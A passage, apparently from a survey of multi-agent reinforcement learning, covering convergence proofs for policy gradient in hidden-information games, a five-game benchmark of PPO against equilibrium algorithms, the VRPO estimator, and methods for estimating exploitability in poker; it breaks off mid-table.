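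The penalty also smooths Φ. In matching pennies, the quadratic penalty from the Stratego section at λ = 0.2 changes player 1's guaranteed payoff from −|*x*| to −2.6*x*² near the equilibrium. The opponent's best response becomes −5*x*, which varies smoothly with *x* instead of jumping.

The proof tracks a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks over time as the players approach the equilibrium. Because it uses this function instead of regret, its guarantee covers the last policy.

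Kalogiannis and Farina prove it for three ways of writing and updating a policy.

| Parameters | Regulariser | Update |
|---|---|---|
| The action probabilities themselves | Euclidean (squared length) | gradient step, then projection onto probabilities above a floor |
| Logits passed through a softmax | entropy | gradient step on the logits, then projection to keep them within a fixed distance of one another |
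| Logits, with natural policy gradient | entropy | multiplicative update, then a step back above the floor |

Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient by how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a softmax policy this gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \pi_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\, e^{\eta\, q_\tau(a)},$$

where $q_\tau$ is the Q-value including later penalties. This is the closed form of magnetic mirror descent with a uniform reference, since a step size of η/(1 + αη) here reproduces a step size of η there. The theorem thus comes close to covering the 2022 algorithm, except that it adds alternation, two speeds and exploration.

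In all three cases, the number of iterations needed for an ε-equilibrium is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/γ, one over the probability floor, the number of actions and $2^D$. The two ordinary gradient versions also need a polynomial number of sampled games at every step. Liu and colleagues have no such polynomial bound. Kalogiannis and Farina do not state the exponents in their main theorems, and they call their analysis loose in places. They count $2^D$ as polynomial because a tree's depth grows only with the logarithm of its size, which is true when most moves offer a real choice.

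### How far the proofs reach

Neither proof covers the programs that play Stratego, and the reasons are more than technical.

- Both proofs rely on tables, in which a program can change the policy at one information state and leave the rest alone. In a neural network, a change of weights affects many information states at once, so a point where no change of weights helps may still be far from a best response.
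- Ataraxos uses one network for both sides, so its two players learn at the same speed. Kalogiannis and Farina need one player to learn faster.
- Ataraxos shrinks its penalty and DeepNash moves its reference policy, whereas the theorems keep both fixed.
- A bound that is polynomial in the size of the game is no help when the tree has 10^535 nodes.

The alternating argument also requires a two-player zero-sum game, because it relies on a single function that one player lowers and the other raises. With three or more players, even computing an approximate equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general. Perfect recall is a milder condition, since every individual player in poker or Stratego can meet it.

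Kalogiannis and Farina tested the natural policy gradient version on the same four small games that Liu and colleagues used. It did about as well as CFR and magnetic mirror descent, but the tested variants included a shrinking penalty and a moving reference, which the theorem does not cover. For larger games, the evidence is experimental. Rudolph and colleagues think the case is growing that one simple policy gradient method could work for games in general. The proofs support this view by showing that hidden information does not by itself cause policy gradient to get stuck, provided that the players explore.

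### Learning from payoffs alone

Even in one-move games, the last policy is harder to get right than the average when players see only their own action and its payoff. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last policy cannot achieve some convergence rates, using a game in which each player has two actions. Player 1 loses 1 with the following probabilities and otherwise loses nothing.

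| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 2/3 − *u* | 1/3 + *u* |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The players do not know *u*, a small positive or negative number. At equilibrium, Player 2 mixes evenly whatever *u* is, but Player 1 plays top with probability 0.59 when *u* = 0.05 and 0.43 when *u* = −0.05. Player 1 therefore has to learn *u* from experience.

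If player 2 plays left with probability 0.5 + *d*, player 1 loses with probability 0.5 + *d*/3 − 2*du* by playing top and 0.5 − *d*/3 by playing bottom. At *d* = 0 both probabilities are 0.5 for every *u*, so player 1 learns nothing about *u*. The evidence from each round grows as (*du*)², so player 1 learns more slowly as player 2 plays better and *d* approaches 0. Detecting the same *u* takes 25 times as many rounds at *d* = 0.1 as at *d* = 0.5.

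If exploitability must stay below about $t^{-r}$ in every round *t*, then so must *d*, and the total evidence after *T* rounds is about $u^2 T^{1-2r}$. Player 1 therefore cannot detect a *u* smaller than about $T^{-(1/2 - r)}$, and an undetected *u* raises exploitability in proportion to its size. The two errors balance when *r* = 1/2 − *r*, so the best possible rate is $t^{-1/4}$.

The limit is slightly weaker if only the expected exploitability matters. Player 2 can then always play left in randomly chosen rounds, each with probability $t^{-r}$, and play evenly in the others. The evidence grows as $u^2 T^{1-r}$, which gives *r* = 1/3. Neither limit applies to an average policy, which converges at $t^{-1/2}$, because player 2 can deviate in every round as long as the deviations cancel out. Halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds at $t^{-1/4}$, 8 times at $t^{-1/3}$ and 4 times at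 $t^{-1/2}$.

Fiegel and colleagues also gave algorithms that reach these rates, each with a drawback. In one, the players use a shared random seed to decide when to explore together and when to play their current averages. Another uses an entropy penalty whose strength is set for a fixed number of rounds, so its guarantee holds only near the end. They could not prove convergence with an entropy penalty that shrinks over time.

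*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), by the same group, removed both drawbacks. Its algorithm is regularised mirror descent with a log-barrier penalty, the sum of −log π(*a*) over the actions, whose strength falls roughly as $t^{-1/4}$. The log-barrier limits the effect of dividing by small probabilities. Suppose an action with probability 0.01 comes up and loses 1, so its estimated loss is 100. With a step size of 0.1 and before rescaling, an entropy-based update multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-10}$, nearly eliminating it. The log-barrier update divides the probability by 1.1, whatever that probability is.

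With high probability, exploitability at every round $t$ is at most a constant times $t^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The players need no shared seed. The constant is large in theory. The result extends to games with several moves and perfect recall, using sequence-form policies. There, every update changes the policy across the whole tree, whereas QFR changes it only at the information states visited. It is an open question whether an update that needs less computation can keep the guarantee.

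### Seeing the opponent's actions

The $t^{-1/4}$ limit disappears in one-move games if each player also sees what the opponent did. In the game above, player 1 could then estimate 2/3 − *u* directly by counting how often top loses against left, even when player 2 mixes evenly. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the last policies in this setting converge at $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability, the same rate as the averaged policies.

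Their algorithm updates its policies only about log *t* times in *t* rounds. It keeps them fixed while it estimates the payoffs, then solves the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty to update them. The penalty keeps some probability on every action, because the players may need to play bad actions to learn how exploitable a good pair is. Mixing the best policy so far with uniform exploration achieves a rate of only $t^{-1/4}$.

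In self-play, one program controls both sides and can record both players' actions, so the slower limit need not apply to training. The limit matters more when separate learners play each other and see only their own results. Hait and colleagues prove their result for one-move games, so it does not show how much recording both players' actions would help in poker.

### General stochastic games and potential games

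Outside two-player zero-sum games, the guarantees become local or need other structure. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, study games with any number of players who all see the state. Gradient dominance holds there too, so a point where no player's gradient predicts a gain is an equilibrium. But the players may never arrive at one, and Giannou and colleagues prove convergence only from starting points near an equilibrium π\* that satisfies

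$$\langle \nabla v(\pi),\, \pi - \pi^*\rangle \;\le\; -\mu\,\lVert \pi - \pi^*\rVert^2$$

for some μ > 0 and all nearby π, where ∇*v* collects each player's own gradient. The condition means that the gradients pull the players back. With high probability, the squared distance then falls as 1/√*n* after *n* games. If the equilibrium is deterministic and every deviation loses something, a modified projection step reaches it in finitely many games.

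Matching pennies fails the condition. The gradients at (*x*, *y*) are (*y*, −*x*), and their dot product with (*x*, *y*) is *xy* − *xy* = 0, so they do not point towards the equilibrium at (0, 0). The theorem therefore does not cover the kind of mixed equilibrium that makes poker and Stratego difficult.

In a potential game, by contrast, a single function rises whenever any player gains by changing policy. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves convergence for potential games with hidden information. Each player runs the same algorithm without communicating, estimating action values from played games and moving its policy a small step towards the best action. As with QFR, the guarantee is for the best policy of the run.

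The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each player's actions must affect only their own hidden state, though payoffs can depend on everyone's. Old observations must also lose relevance at a steady rate ρ, so that a policy can rely on just the last *m* of them. In a game of *H* steps, ignoring the older observations changes a player's value by at most $4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$. With *H* = 20 and ρ = 0.5, a window of 15 observations keeps this bound just under 0.1.

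The number of games grows exponentially with the window, but not with the number of players. With two actions per player, an accuracy of 0.1 and observations that each have a probability of at least 0.5 in every state, the bound for a window of 15 contains a factor of 40^30, or about 10^48. These assumptions don't hold in poker, because a bet changes the opponent's situation and a card dealt at the start matters until the end. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave the extension to two-player zero-sum games for later work.

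## The five-game benchmark: PPO against purpose-built equilibrium algorithms

The convergence proofs for policy gradient cover only tabular policies, so only experiments can show how well it works with neural networks. For about a decade, most researchers expected it to fail in games with hidden information because it cycles in matching pennies. They built neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR instead, since these algorithms have convergence guarantees, and used plain policy gradient mainly as a weak baseline.

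Rudolph and colleagues tested this view with about 7,000 training runs on five games, each small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly but thousands of times larger than Leduc poker. None of the purpose-built algorithms beat well-tuned policy gradient.

### Reasons to doubt the old view

Each of the older algorithms has a drawback when neural networks replace tables. Every round of fictitious play or double oracle requires a complete training run, and CFR relies on very noisy estimates of counterfactual values. ESCHER, a 2023 method based on CFR, avoids this noise by collecting data through uniformly random play, but random play seldom reaches the situations that matter between good players.

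Magnetic mirror descent has none of these problems, and it performed comparably to CFR in small games. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that its update does the same three things as older policy gradient algorithms such as PPO, and asked why PPO had seemed to perform so poorly in earlier papers.

One possible answer is that the details of the update matter. Magnetic mirror descent limits each step with the divergence KL(π, π_t), whereas most policy gradient methods use clipping or the reverse divergence, KL(π_t, π). This difference clearly matters for tabular policies, where a good result requires high precision, but the evidence is weaker for neural networks.

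The other possible explanation is that nobody had tuned PPO properly. Tuning takes a lot of compute, and researchers have little incentive to improve a baseline, especially one they expect to fail. Many papers also evaluated PPO by matches against other programs, which can mislead tuning in games where A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Magnetic mirror descent worked with a much larger entropy bonus than people use in single-player problems, so a normal search might never have tried a suitable value.

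### The three ingredients of PPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) plays a batch of games with the current policy, then updates the network over several passes through the batch, four by default. Its objective has three terms.

1. **Value.** The update raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. A critic network helps to estimate the advantage *A* of each action that came up.
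2. **Entropy.** A bonus rewards the policy for staying random. With a coefficient of 0.05 and two actions, an even mixture earns a bonus 0.018 higher than a 90–10 mixture does.
3. **Step size.** Because the program reuses each batch, it could drift far from the policy that produced the data. PPO prevents this by clipping.

Let *r* be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games. For each action in the batch, PPO maximises

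$$\min\{\,r A,\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\,\},$$

where "clip" moves *r* to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose an action had probability 0.2 and ε is 0.1. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.22 and is flat after that, so the gradient has no reason to push further. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.18.

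In the benchmark, magnetic mirror descent uses the same PPO code with one extra term, a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. A third policy gradient method, PPG (phasic policy gradient, 2020), is a variant of PPO that trains the critic partly in separate phases.

### The five games

Leduc poker, the usual test game, has only 936 information states, so a program visits each one many times and must learn precise probabilities to do well. Rudolph and colleagues argue that large games are different because a program must play sensibly in a vast number of situations it has never seen. They chose five games of intermediate size for their benchmark.

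| Game | Game states | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| 3×3 Dark Hex, abrupt | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

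In Liar's Dice, players roll their dice in secret, then take turns making ever higher claims about how many dice in total show a given face, until one calls the other a liar. The other four games are Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, each played under two sets of rules. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again under the classical rules but loses the turn under the abrupt rules.

Classical Dark Hex is unusual among the five games because the first player has a deterministic policy that always wins. That policy opens in a corner and then tries cells in a fixed order. Each failed try reveals an opposing stone, and the list of cells is always one longer than the number of unseen stones, so some try must succeed. A best-responding first player therefore earns 1 against any opponent, so every policy for the second player is an equilibrium policy. Exploitability in this game measures only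 how far the first player's policy falls short of a certain win.

### Exact exploitability in under two minutes

OpenSpiel's best-response routine runs out of memory on all five games, even on a machine with 256 gigabytes. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a faster routine that works in the sequence form, which for these games is roughly a thousand times more compact than the game tree.

1. Convert both policies to sequence-form vectors *x* and *y*. This takes time proportional to the number of information states, about ten million.
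2. Compute $Ay$ and $-A^\top x$, which give the payoff of each of a player's sequences against the other player's policy. The matrix *A* is too large to store, so the program generates its entries as it needs them. In the board games it splits the work among processor threads by the first two moves, which can go 81 ways.
3. Find each player's best response with the usual backward pass and halve the sum of the two results.

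The whole calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. In Liar's Dice, the program can also calculate payoffs only once per sequence of bids, because all bids are public and all the dice are rolled at the start. For a smaller version with four-sided dice, this cuts the time for a best response from 527 seconds in OpenSpiel to 0.45 seconds.

The same software can solve the games with tables. After 512 iterations, a variant of CFR that discounts old regrets had an exploitability of about 0.001 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.0004 in both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, while fictitious play was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in those three games. The formula in the software's documentation doesn't divide by two, so these figures may be NashConv instead. Solving the games therefore doesn't require a neural network, and the benchmark tests how well algorithms learn from sampled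 play.

### How the comparison worked

The seven algorithms were the three policy gradient methods (PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent), neural fictitious self-play, PSRO (the neural version of double oracle), ESCHER and Regularised Nash Dynamics. Rudolph and colleagues used existing implementations where they could, and checked the code they had to change by reproducing earlier results, such as the original magnetic mirror descent paper's estimates for two of the games.

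In the first of two stages, each algorithm played each game with 50 different settings, using three random seeds per setting and 10 million steps per run, for a total of 5,250 runs. Each setting multiplied the default values by random powers of two between 1/8 and 8, with a variant of this rule for quantities that cannot exceed 1. In the second stage, the five best settings for each algorithm and game ran again with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs. Some settings rank among the best partly by luck, so the first-stage results would make every algorithm look better than it is. All the algorithms used networks of the same size, and the experiment took more than 345,000 processor hours. An earlier version of the study, with 5,600 runs, left out Liar's Dice.

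### Results

The three policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability and were about level with one another. The others did worse in different ways.

- ESCHER was not competitive in any game.
- PSRO did badly in abrupt Dark Hex and both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe. In classical Dark Hex, several of its settings found an equilibrium with some seeds but not with others. This may be because a single deterministic policy is enough there, and PSRO builds its mixtures from such policies.
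- Neural fictitious self-play and Regularised Nash Dynamics came close to the policy gradient methods, or matched them, in a few cases but usually did worse.

PSRO performed very poorly. In abrupt Dark Hex, at least half of its 50 settings ended with an exploitability of 1, the maximum. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that its best responses needed longer training, so they repeated the search on the four board games with 20 times as many games per response, but the results got worse. In abrupt Dark Hex, the exploitability reached by the best tenth of settings rose from 0.75 to 0.93, presumably because longer training for each response left time for fewer rounds.

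In head-to-head play, Rudolph and colleagues used the seed with median exploitability for each setting instead of the best one. The table shows PPO's average winnings per game when each side moves first in half the games.

| Game | Magnetic mirror descent | PPG | Neural fictitious self-play | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
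| Dark Hex, abrupt | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Liar's Dice has no draws, so a margin of 0.49 corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The published tables omit Regularised Nash Dynamics, but Rudolph and colleagues report that it performed close to or worse than the policy gradient methods in these matches too.

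The results also support the explanation that earlier researchers had not tuned PPO. Averaged over the games, Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest exploitability with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven widely used software libraries set PPO's default between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who used these defaults would have seen PPO fail and could easily have blamed the algorithm.

### How far the benchmark reaches

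Rudolph and colleagues say that their results support the hypothesis but do not establish it. Four of the five games are similar, and the ranking of the algorithms varies even among the five. Each older family of algorithms has only one representative, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. The budget was fixed at 10 million steps, and preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms keep improving after that, so a slower one might catch up. The losing algorithms may also have good settings outside the range searched.

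All the algorithms had the same number of attempts in the search, but the policy gradient methods had the further advantage of starting closer to good settings. Their default entropy coefficient of 0.05 came from the 2022 work on magnetic mirror descent, which had used two of the same games. The defaults for neural fictitious self-play came from an example for Leduc poker.

The study has influenced other researchers' choice of algorithms. Yu and colleagues left CFR-based methods out of their comparison because of these results, and *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses PPO with a penalty for deviating from a uniform policy as one of its two basic solvers. Others still prefer the older methods. *BluffJAX* (2026), a set of fast bluffing games, combines PPO with neural fictitious self-play because of the danger of cycling.

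Two studies test these methods on different games, company takeovers modelled as auctions. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) argues that the last iterate of policy gradient cycles, so it evaluates an average of late policies. The argument holds for plain gradient steps, but a large enough entropy bonus damps the cycling. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) used the same kind of average in a three-round auction with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, lower than CFR within its budget, and PPO was competitive but depended on the random seed. Neural fictitious self-play only reduced exploitability from 1.83 to 1.16 in 300,000 games. A plainer deep policy gradient method stalled near 0.37, so the choice of policy gradient method can matter a great deal.

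### Why PPO's advantage estimates stay noisy

The benchmark left open whether PPO itself could do better with hidden information. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identify a source of noise in PPO that grows out of the randomness of equilibrium play. PPO usually estimates advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the surprises along a sampled game:

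$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\lambda\gamma)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of how much the player will earn from game state *s*, and γ is a discount factor, which is 1 in these games. λ, usually 0.95, determines how much later surprises count. During training the critic can see the whole game, including hidden cards and coins, but the policy cannot.

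In the earlier matching pennies example, player 1 plays heads with probability 0.7 and player 2 with probability 0.6. Player 2 chooses second, without seeing player 1's coin. We assume a perfect critic and λ = 1. Player 1's expected payoff is 0.08 at the start and 0.2 after playing heads, so the true advantage of heads is 0.12.

The first surprise is 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12, which is exactly the true advantage. But GAE then adds the surprise from player 2's move. If player 2 lays heads, player 1 wins 1 instead of the expected 0.2, a surprise of 0.8. If player 2 lays tails, the surprise is −1.2. The estimate is therefore 0.92 in 60% of games and −1.08 in the other 40%. It is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 0.98, about eight times the advantage. Player 1 would have to average 67 games to bring the standard error down to the size of the advantage.

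At equilibrium both players mix evenly and the true advantage of heads is 0, yet the estimate is always 1 or −1. If player 2 could see player 1's coin, the noise would vanish, because player 2 would always lay the opposite side and the critic would predict this. In most single-player problems the policy's randomness also fades during training, but at a mixed equilibrium it persists, so a better critic cannot remove this noise.

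Fan and Farina remove it by giving the critic a value for every action. Their estimator, Q-boosting, is

$$\hat A_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{k\ge 0}(\lambda\gamma)^k\,\delta^+_{t+k}, \qquad \delta^+_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t),$$

where *V*(*s*) is now the average of *Q*(*s*, *a*) over the actions, weighted by the current policy. Each surprise compares what happened with the value of the action that the player actually took.

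In the example, the critic gives heads a value of 0.2 at the start, so the first part of the estimate is 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12. When player 2 lays tails, player 1 loses 1, but the critic's value for that action was already −1, so the surprise is 0. When player 2 lays heads, the payoff and the value are both 1, so the surprise is again 0. The estimate is therefore 0.12 in every game.

Q-boosting replaces the noise from sampled actions with the critic's errors. Fan and Farina prove that with λ = 1 the resulting policy gradient is correct on average for any critic. They also prove that Q-boosting with a sufficiently accurate critic has a smaller error than GAE with a perfect one whenever some later decision involves actions of different value. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, a critic is accurate enough if every value is within 0.25 of the truth.

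The averaging requires a value for every legal action, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands. Fan and Farina therefore split complicated moves into several small choices. In dou dizhu, this reduces the largest number of options at one step from 27,472 to 35.

### VRPO's exploitability in three of the games

PPO with Q-boosting is called VRPO (variance-reduced policy optimisation). It keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty that pulls the policy towards uniform and shrinks during training. Each training iteration takes 4% to 9% longer than with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic also sees the whole game.

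Fan and Farina calculated exact exploitability in Liar's Dice and the two abrupt board games. They compared VRPO with MAPPO, magnetic mirror descent, PPG and IPPO (a version of PPO without the all-seeing critic). Each method used the same network design and about 4 million games per run. In the board games this is at least 20 million moves, twice the budget of the earlier benchmark. The larger budget may help explain why the baselines also beat the results of Rudolph and colleagues.

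VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than every baseline's in all three games, but this lead depends on the strength of the penalty. VRPO did best at the shared default strength of 0.1, while several baselines did better at 0.05. The table comes from a separate set of runs that varied the strength.

| Game | VRPO | Best baseline at strength 0.1 | Best baseline at its own best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
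| Dark Hex, abrupt | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.095 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.103 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.099 | 0.111 | 0.102 |

With each method at its best strength, the lead shrank to 9%, 14% and 3%, and the 3% lead was within the margin of error. VRPO was also more sensitive to the choice of strength. At 0.02, its exploitability rose to between 0.23 and 0.33, higher than any baseline's.

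Another set of runs supports the explanation more directly. With λ = 0, GAE ignores later temporal-difference errors and so avoids the noise from future actions. This lowered MAPPO's exploitability in all three games, for example from 0.117 to 0.104 in Liar's Dice. VRPO still did better, at 0.084 to 0.092 depending on λ. IPPO got worse with λ = 0, probably because its critic cannot see the hidden information and its estimates are too poor to use alone.

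All these figures are far above the 0.001 or less that the table-based solvers reached in the board games. An opponent who earns 0.09 per game wins about 54.5% of games if there are no draws.

Rudolph and colleagues count 15.7 million information states in Liar's Dice, while Fan and Farina count 52.4 million in the same game. The figures match two different ways of counting. Bids must rise, so each of the 20 possible bids can appear at most once, which gives 2^20 possible sequences of bids. Two five-sided dice have 15 different results if their order is ignored and 25 if it is not. The smaller figure equals 15 × 2^20. The larger equals 25 × 2^21, which keeps the order of the dice and also counts the sequences that a call of "liar" has ended.

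### VRPO in dou dizhu and poker

Dou dizhu pits a landlord against two peasants, and its exact exploitability cannot feasibly be computed. Fan and Farina trained VRPO for about 55 hours on four graphics processors, then tested it on 100,000 deals against each of two earlier programs. VRPO and its opponent swapped sides on the same cards. A landlord who wins a basic game earns 2 points, and each peasant loses 1. Certain card combinations double the stakes.

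| Match | Average gain per deal |
|---|---|
| VRPO against PerfectDou | 0.152 ± 0.004 |
| VRPO against DouZero | 0.286 ± 0.004 |
| PerfectDou against DouZero | 0.141 ± 0.004 |

Playing as peasants, VRPO earned 0.811 points per deal against a PerfectDou landlord, while PerfectDou earned 0.507 against a VRPO landlord. Half of that difference is the 0.152 shown in the table. VRPO overtook PerfectDou with about 40% as much training, and it learned only from final results, whereas PerfectDou also used a hand-designed training signal.

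For two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds, training took about 63 hours on the same hardware. Earlier programs trained by self-play had to choose from a short list of bet sizes. VRPO instead builds each bet digit by digit, although training forces the fifth raise in a betting round to be all-in. Over a million hands against the 2022 version of Slumbot, a strong poker program, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand (always folding would lose 750).

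Fan and Farina do not call this a decisive win. If the margin of error is one standard error, as in their dou dizhu results, the lead is only 1.7 standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval would include zero. The result is still good for a program that does no search during play.

Neither match measures VRPO's exploitability, partly because the program did not play its trained policy unchanged. In dou dizhu it always chose the most likely action. Such a deterministic policy can beat programs that do not adapt to it, but a best response might exploit it heavily. Against Slumbot, the program sharpened its probabilities, which suppressed bad moves, such as opening all-in, that the uniform penalty had kept in the policy. The exploitability figures for the three smaller games describe the trained policies unchanged.

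## Estimating exploitability by training an opponent

Fan and Farina measured VRPO in no-limit hold'em by playing matches because the game is too large to compute an exact best response. The alternative is to search for an opponent that beats the policy. That opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win, and a better search gives a tighter bound.

### Why exact best responses run out

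Yu and colleagues fix the other player's policy and treat the search for a best response as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker with incomplete information. In general, the player needs a separate decision at every information state, and the number of information states grows exponentially with the length of the game. If the player has three actions per turn and then sees one of three replies, the number grows ninefold each turn, reaching 59,049 after five turns and about 10^19 after twenty.

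In practice, the limit for computing exploitability exactly lies somewhere between the games in the five-game benchmark and full-sized games. Yu and colleagues computed it exactly in four games, the largest with 27 million information states. Their other three games have more than 10^20 information states each, and for those they estimated exploitability by training a PPO opponent for 10,000 updates.

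### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 9.17 × 10^17 game states. Visiting each one once at three billion states per second would take about ten years. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) computed exact best responses in this game with four techniques that reduce the computation.

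- They walked the tree of public events (bets and shared cards) and handled all of a player's 1,326 possible hands together at each point. The program then had to look up the opponent's policy far less often, which they estimate made it 110 times faster.
- At the end of a hand, they sorted the private hands by strength and compared them in one sweep instead of pair by pair. This step became 7.7 times faster.
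- They merged deals that differ only in the names of the suits, which made the public tree 21.5 times smaller.
- They split the rest into 24,570 independent pieces.

One evaluation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. Johanson and colleagues evaluated seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The programs' exploitability ranged from 135 to 422 thousandths of a big blind per game. On the same scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

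They also found that measuring exploitability in a simplified game can be misleading. Poker programs of the time merged similar hands, solved the smaller game with CFR and played the resulting strategy in the real one. As CFR ran for longer, exploitability in the smaller game kept falling, but exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose.

In 2015 a program called Cepheus all but solved heads-up limit hold'em, a game with over 10^14 information states, by running CFR+ on 4,800 processors for 68 days (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015, *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*). *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues) calls the game "essentially weakly solved". Bowling explains in the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold 'em* (2015) that "essentially" means someone could play the perfect counter-policy for 200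 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years (about 61 million hands) and still not be 95% sure of being ahead.

No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size, and the competition's version has over 10^160 decision points. The reductions in computation that made it feasible to calculate exploitability exactly in limit hold'em are far too small for a game of this size.

### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) replaces the full calculation with an opponent that takes little compute and looks one action ahead. This opponent needs the probability that the tested policy gives each action with each hand. It then plays ordinary poker as follows.

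1. At the start of a hand, treat all private hands that the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the opponent, multiply the probability of each hand by the probability that the tested policy takes that action with it, and rescale. By Bayes' rule, this gives the exact probabilities of the opponent's hands.
3. Work out the chance *w* of winning if both players only check or call from here on. Calling is worth *wP* − (1 − *w*)*c*, where *P* is the pot and *c* is the cost of the call.
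4. For each possible raise *a*, work out the probability *f* that the opponent folds and the chance *w′* of beating the hands that do not fold. The raise is worth

$$fP + (1-f)\left[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\right].$$

5. Take the most valuable option, or fold if none is worth more than zero.

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the searcher's hand beats half of the opponent's possible hands. Checking is worth 5 big blinds. If the searcher bets 10, the opponent folds the weaker half of its possible hands 80% of the time and the stronger half 50% of the time. Overall, the opponent folds 65% of the time, stays in with a losing hand 10% of the time and stays in with a winning hand 25% of the time. The bet is worth 0.65 × 10 + 0.10 × 20 − 0.25 × 10 = 6 big blinds, so the searcher bets.

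The searcher plays a legal policy, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of a best response. Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs and a fifth that distinguishes every hand but models only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. The table gives the searcher's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the rows marked "last two", the searcher only checked or called in the first two betting rounds.

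| Searcher's options | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 | All hands, four actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | all | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in | last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes | all | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes | last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

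With 97.5% confidence, each of the four competition programs loses over 3,180 to a worst-case opponent, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Yet the best three programs of 2016, including Slumbot and Act1, had finished within 24 of one another in their matches. Most of the loss appeared even when the searcher used only bet sizes that the programs had probably prepared for. Lisý and Bowling therefore attribute the loss more to the merging of similar hands than to the limited list of bets.

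The table also shows how unreliable the searcher is. A best response can never do worse with more options, but against Hyperborean 2013 the searcher won 1,048 when it could only fold or call, and 619 when it could also bet in every round. It bets too much before it has learned enough about the opponent's hand. Against the program that distinguishes every hand, the searcher lost 536 with the same four actions, while an exact best response restricted to those actions wins 90.

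### Approximate exploitability

Local best response relies on the poker rule of thumb that both players will check or call to the end. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces this rule with a deeper search and a neural network trained to beat the tested policy. The network estimates the value of each information state and which actions are promising. At each decision, the program runs a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It samples the opponent's hidden information from its exact probabilities given the tested policy, then simulates a line of moves from there. In the games with hidden information, it repeats both steps 800 times. The network then trains on the most-visited actions and the final result of the game.

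Timbers and colleagues compared the result with exact NashConv in two small games. One version of the searcher stored its values in a table and the other used the network.

| Game | Tested policy | Exact NashConv | Found with a table | Found with a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | random play | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.47 |
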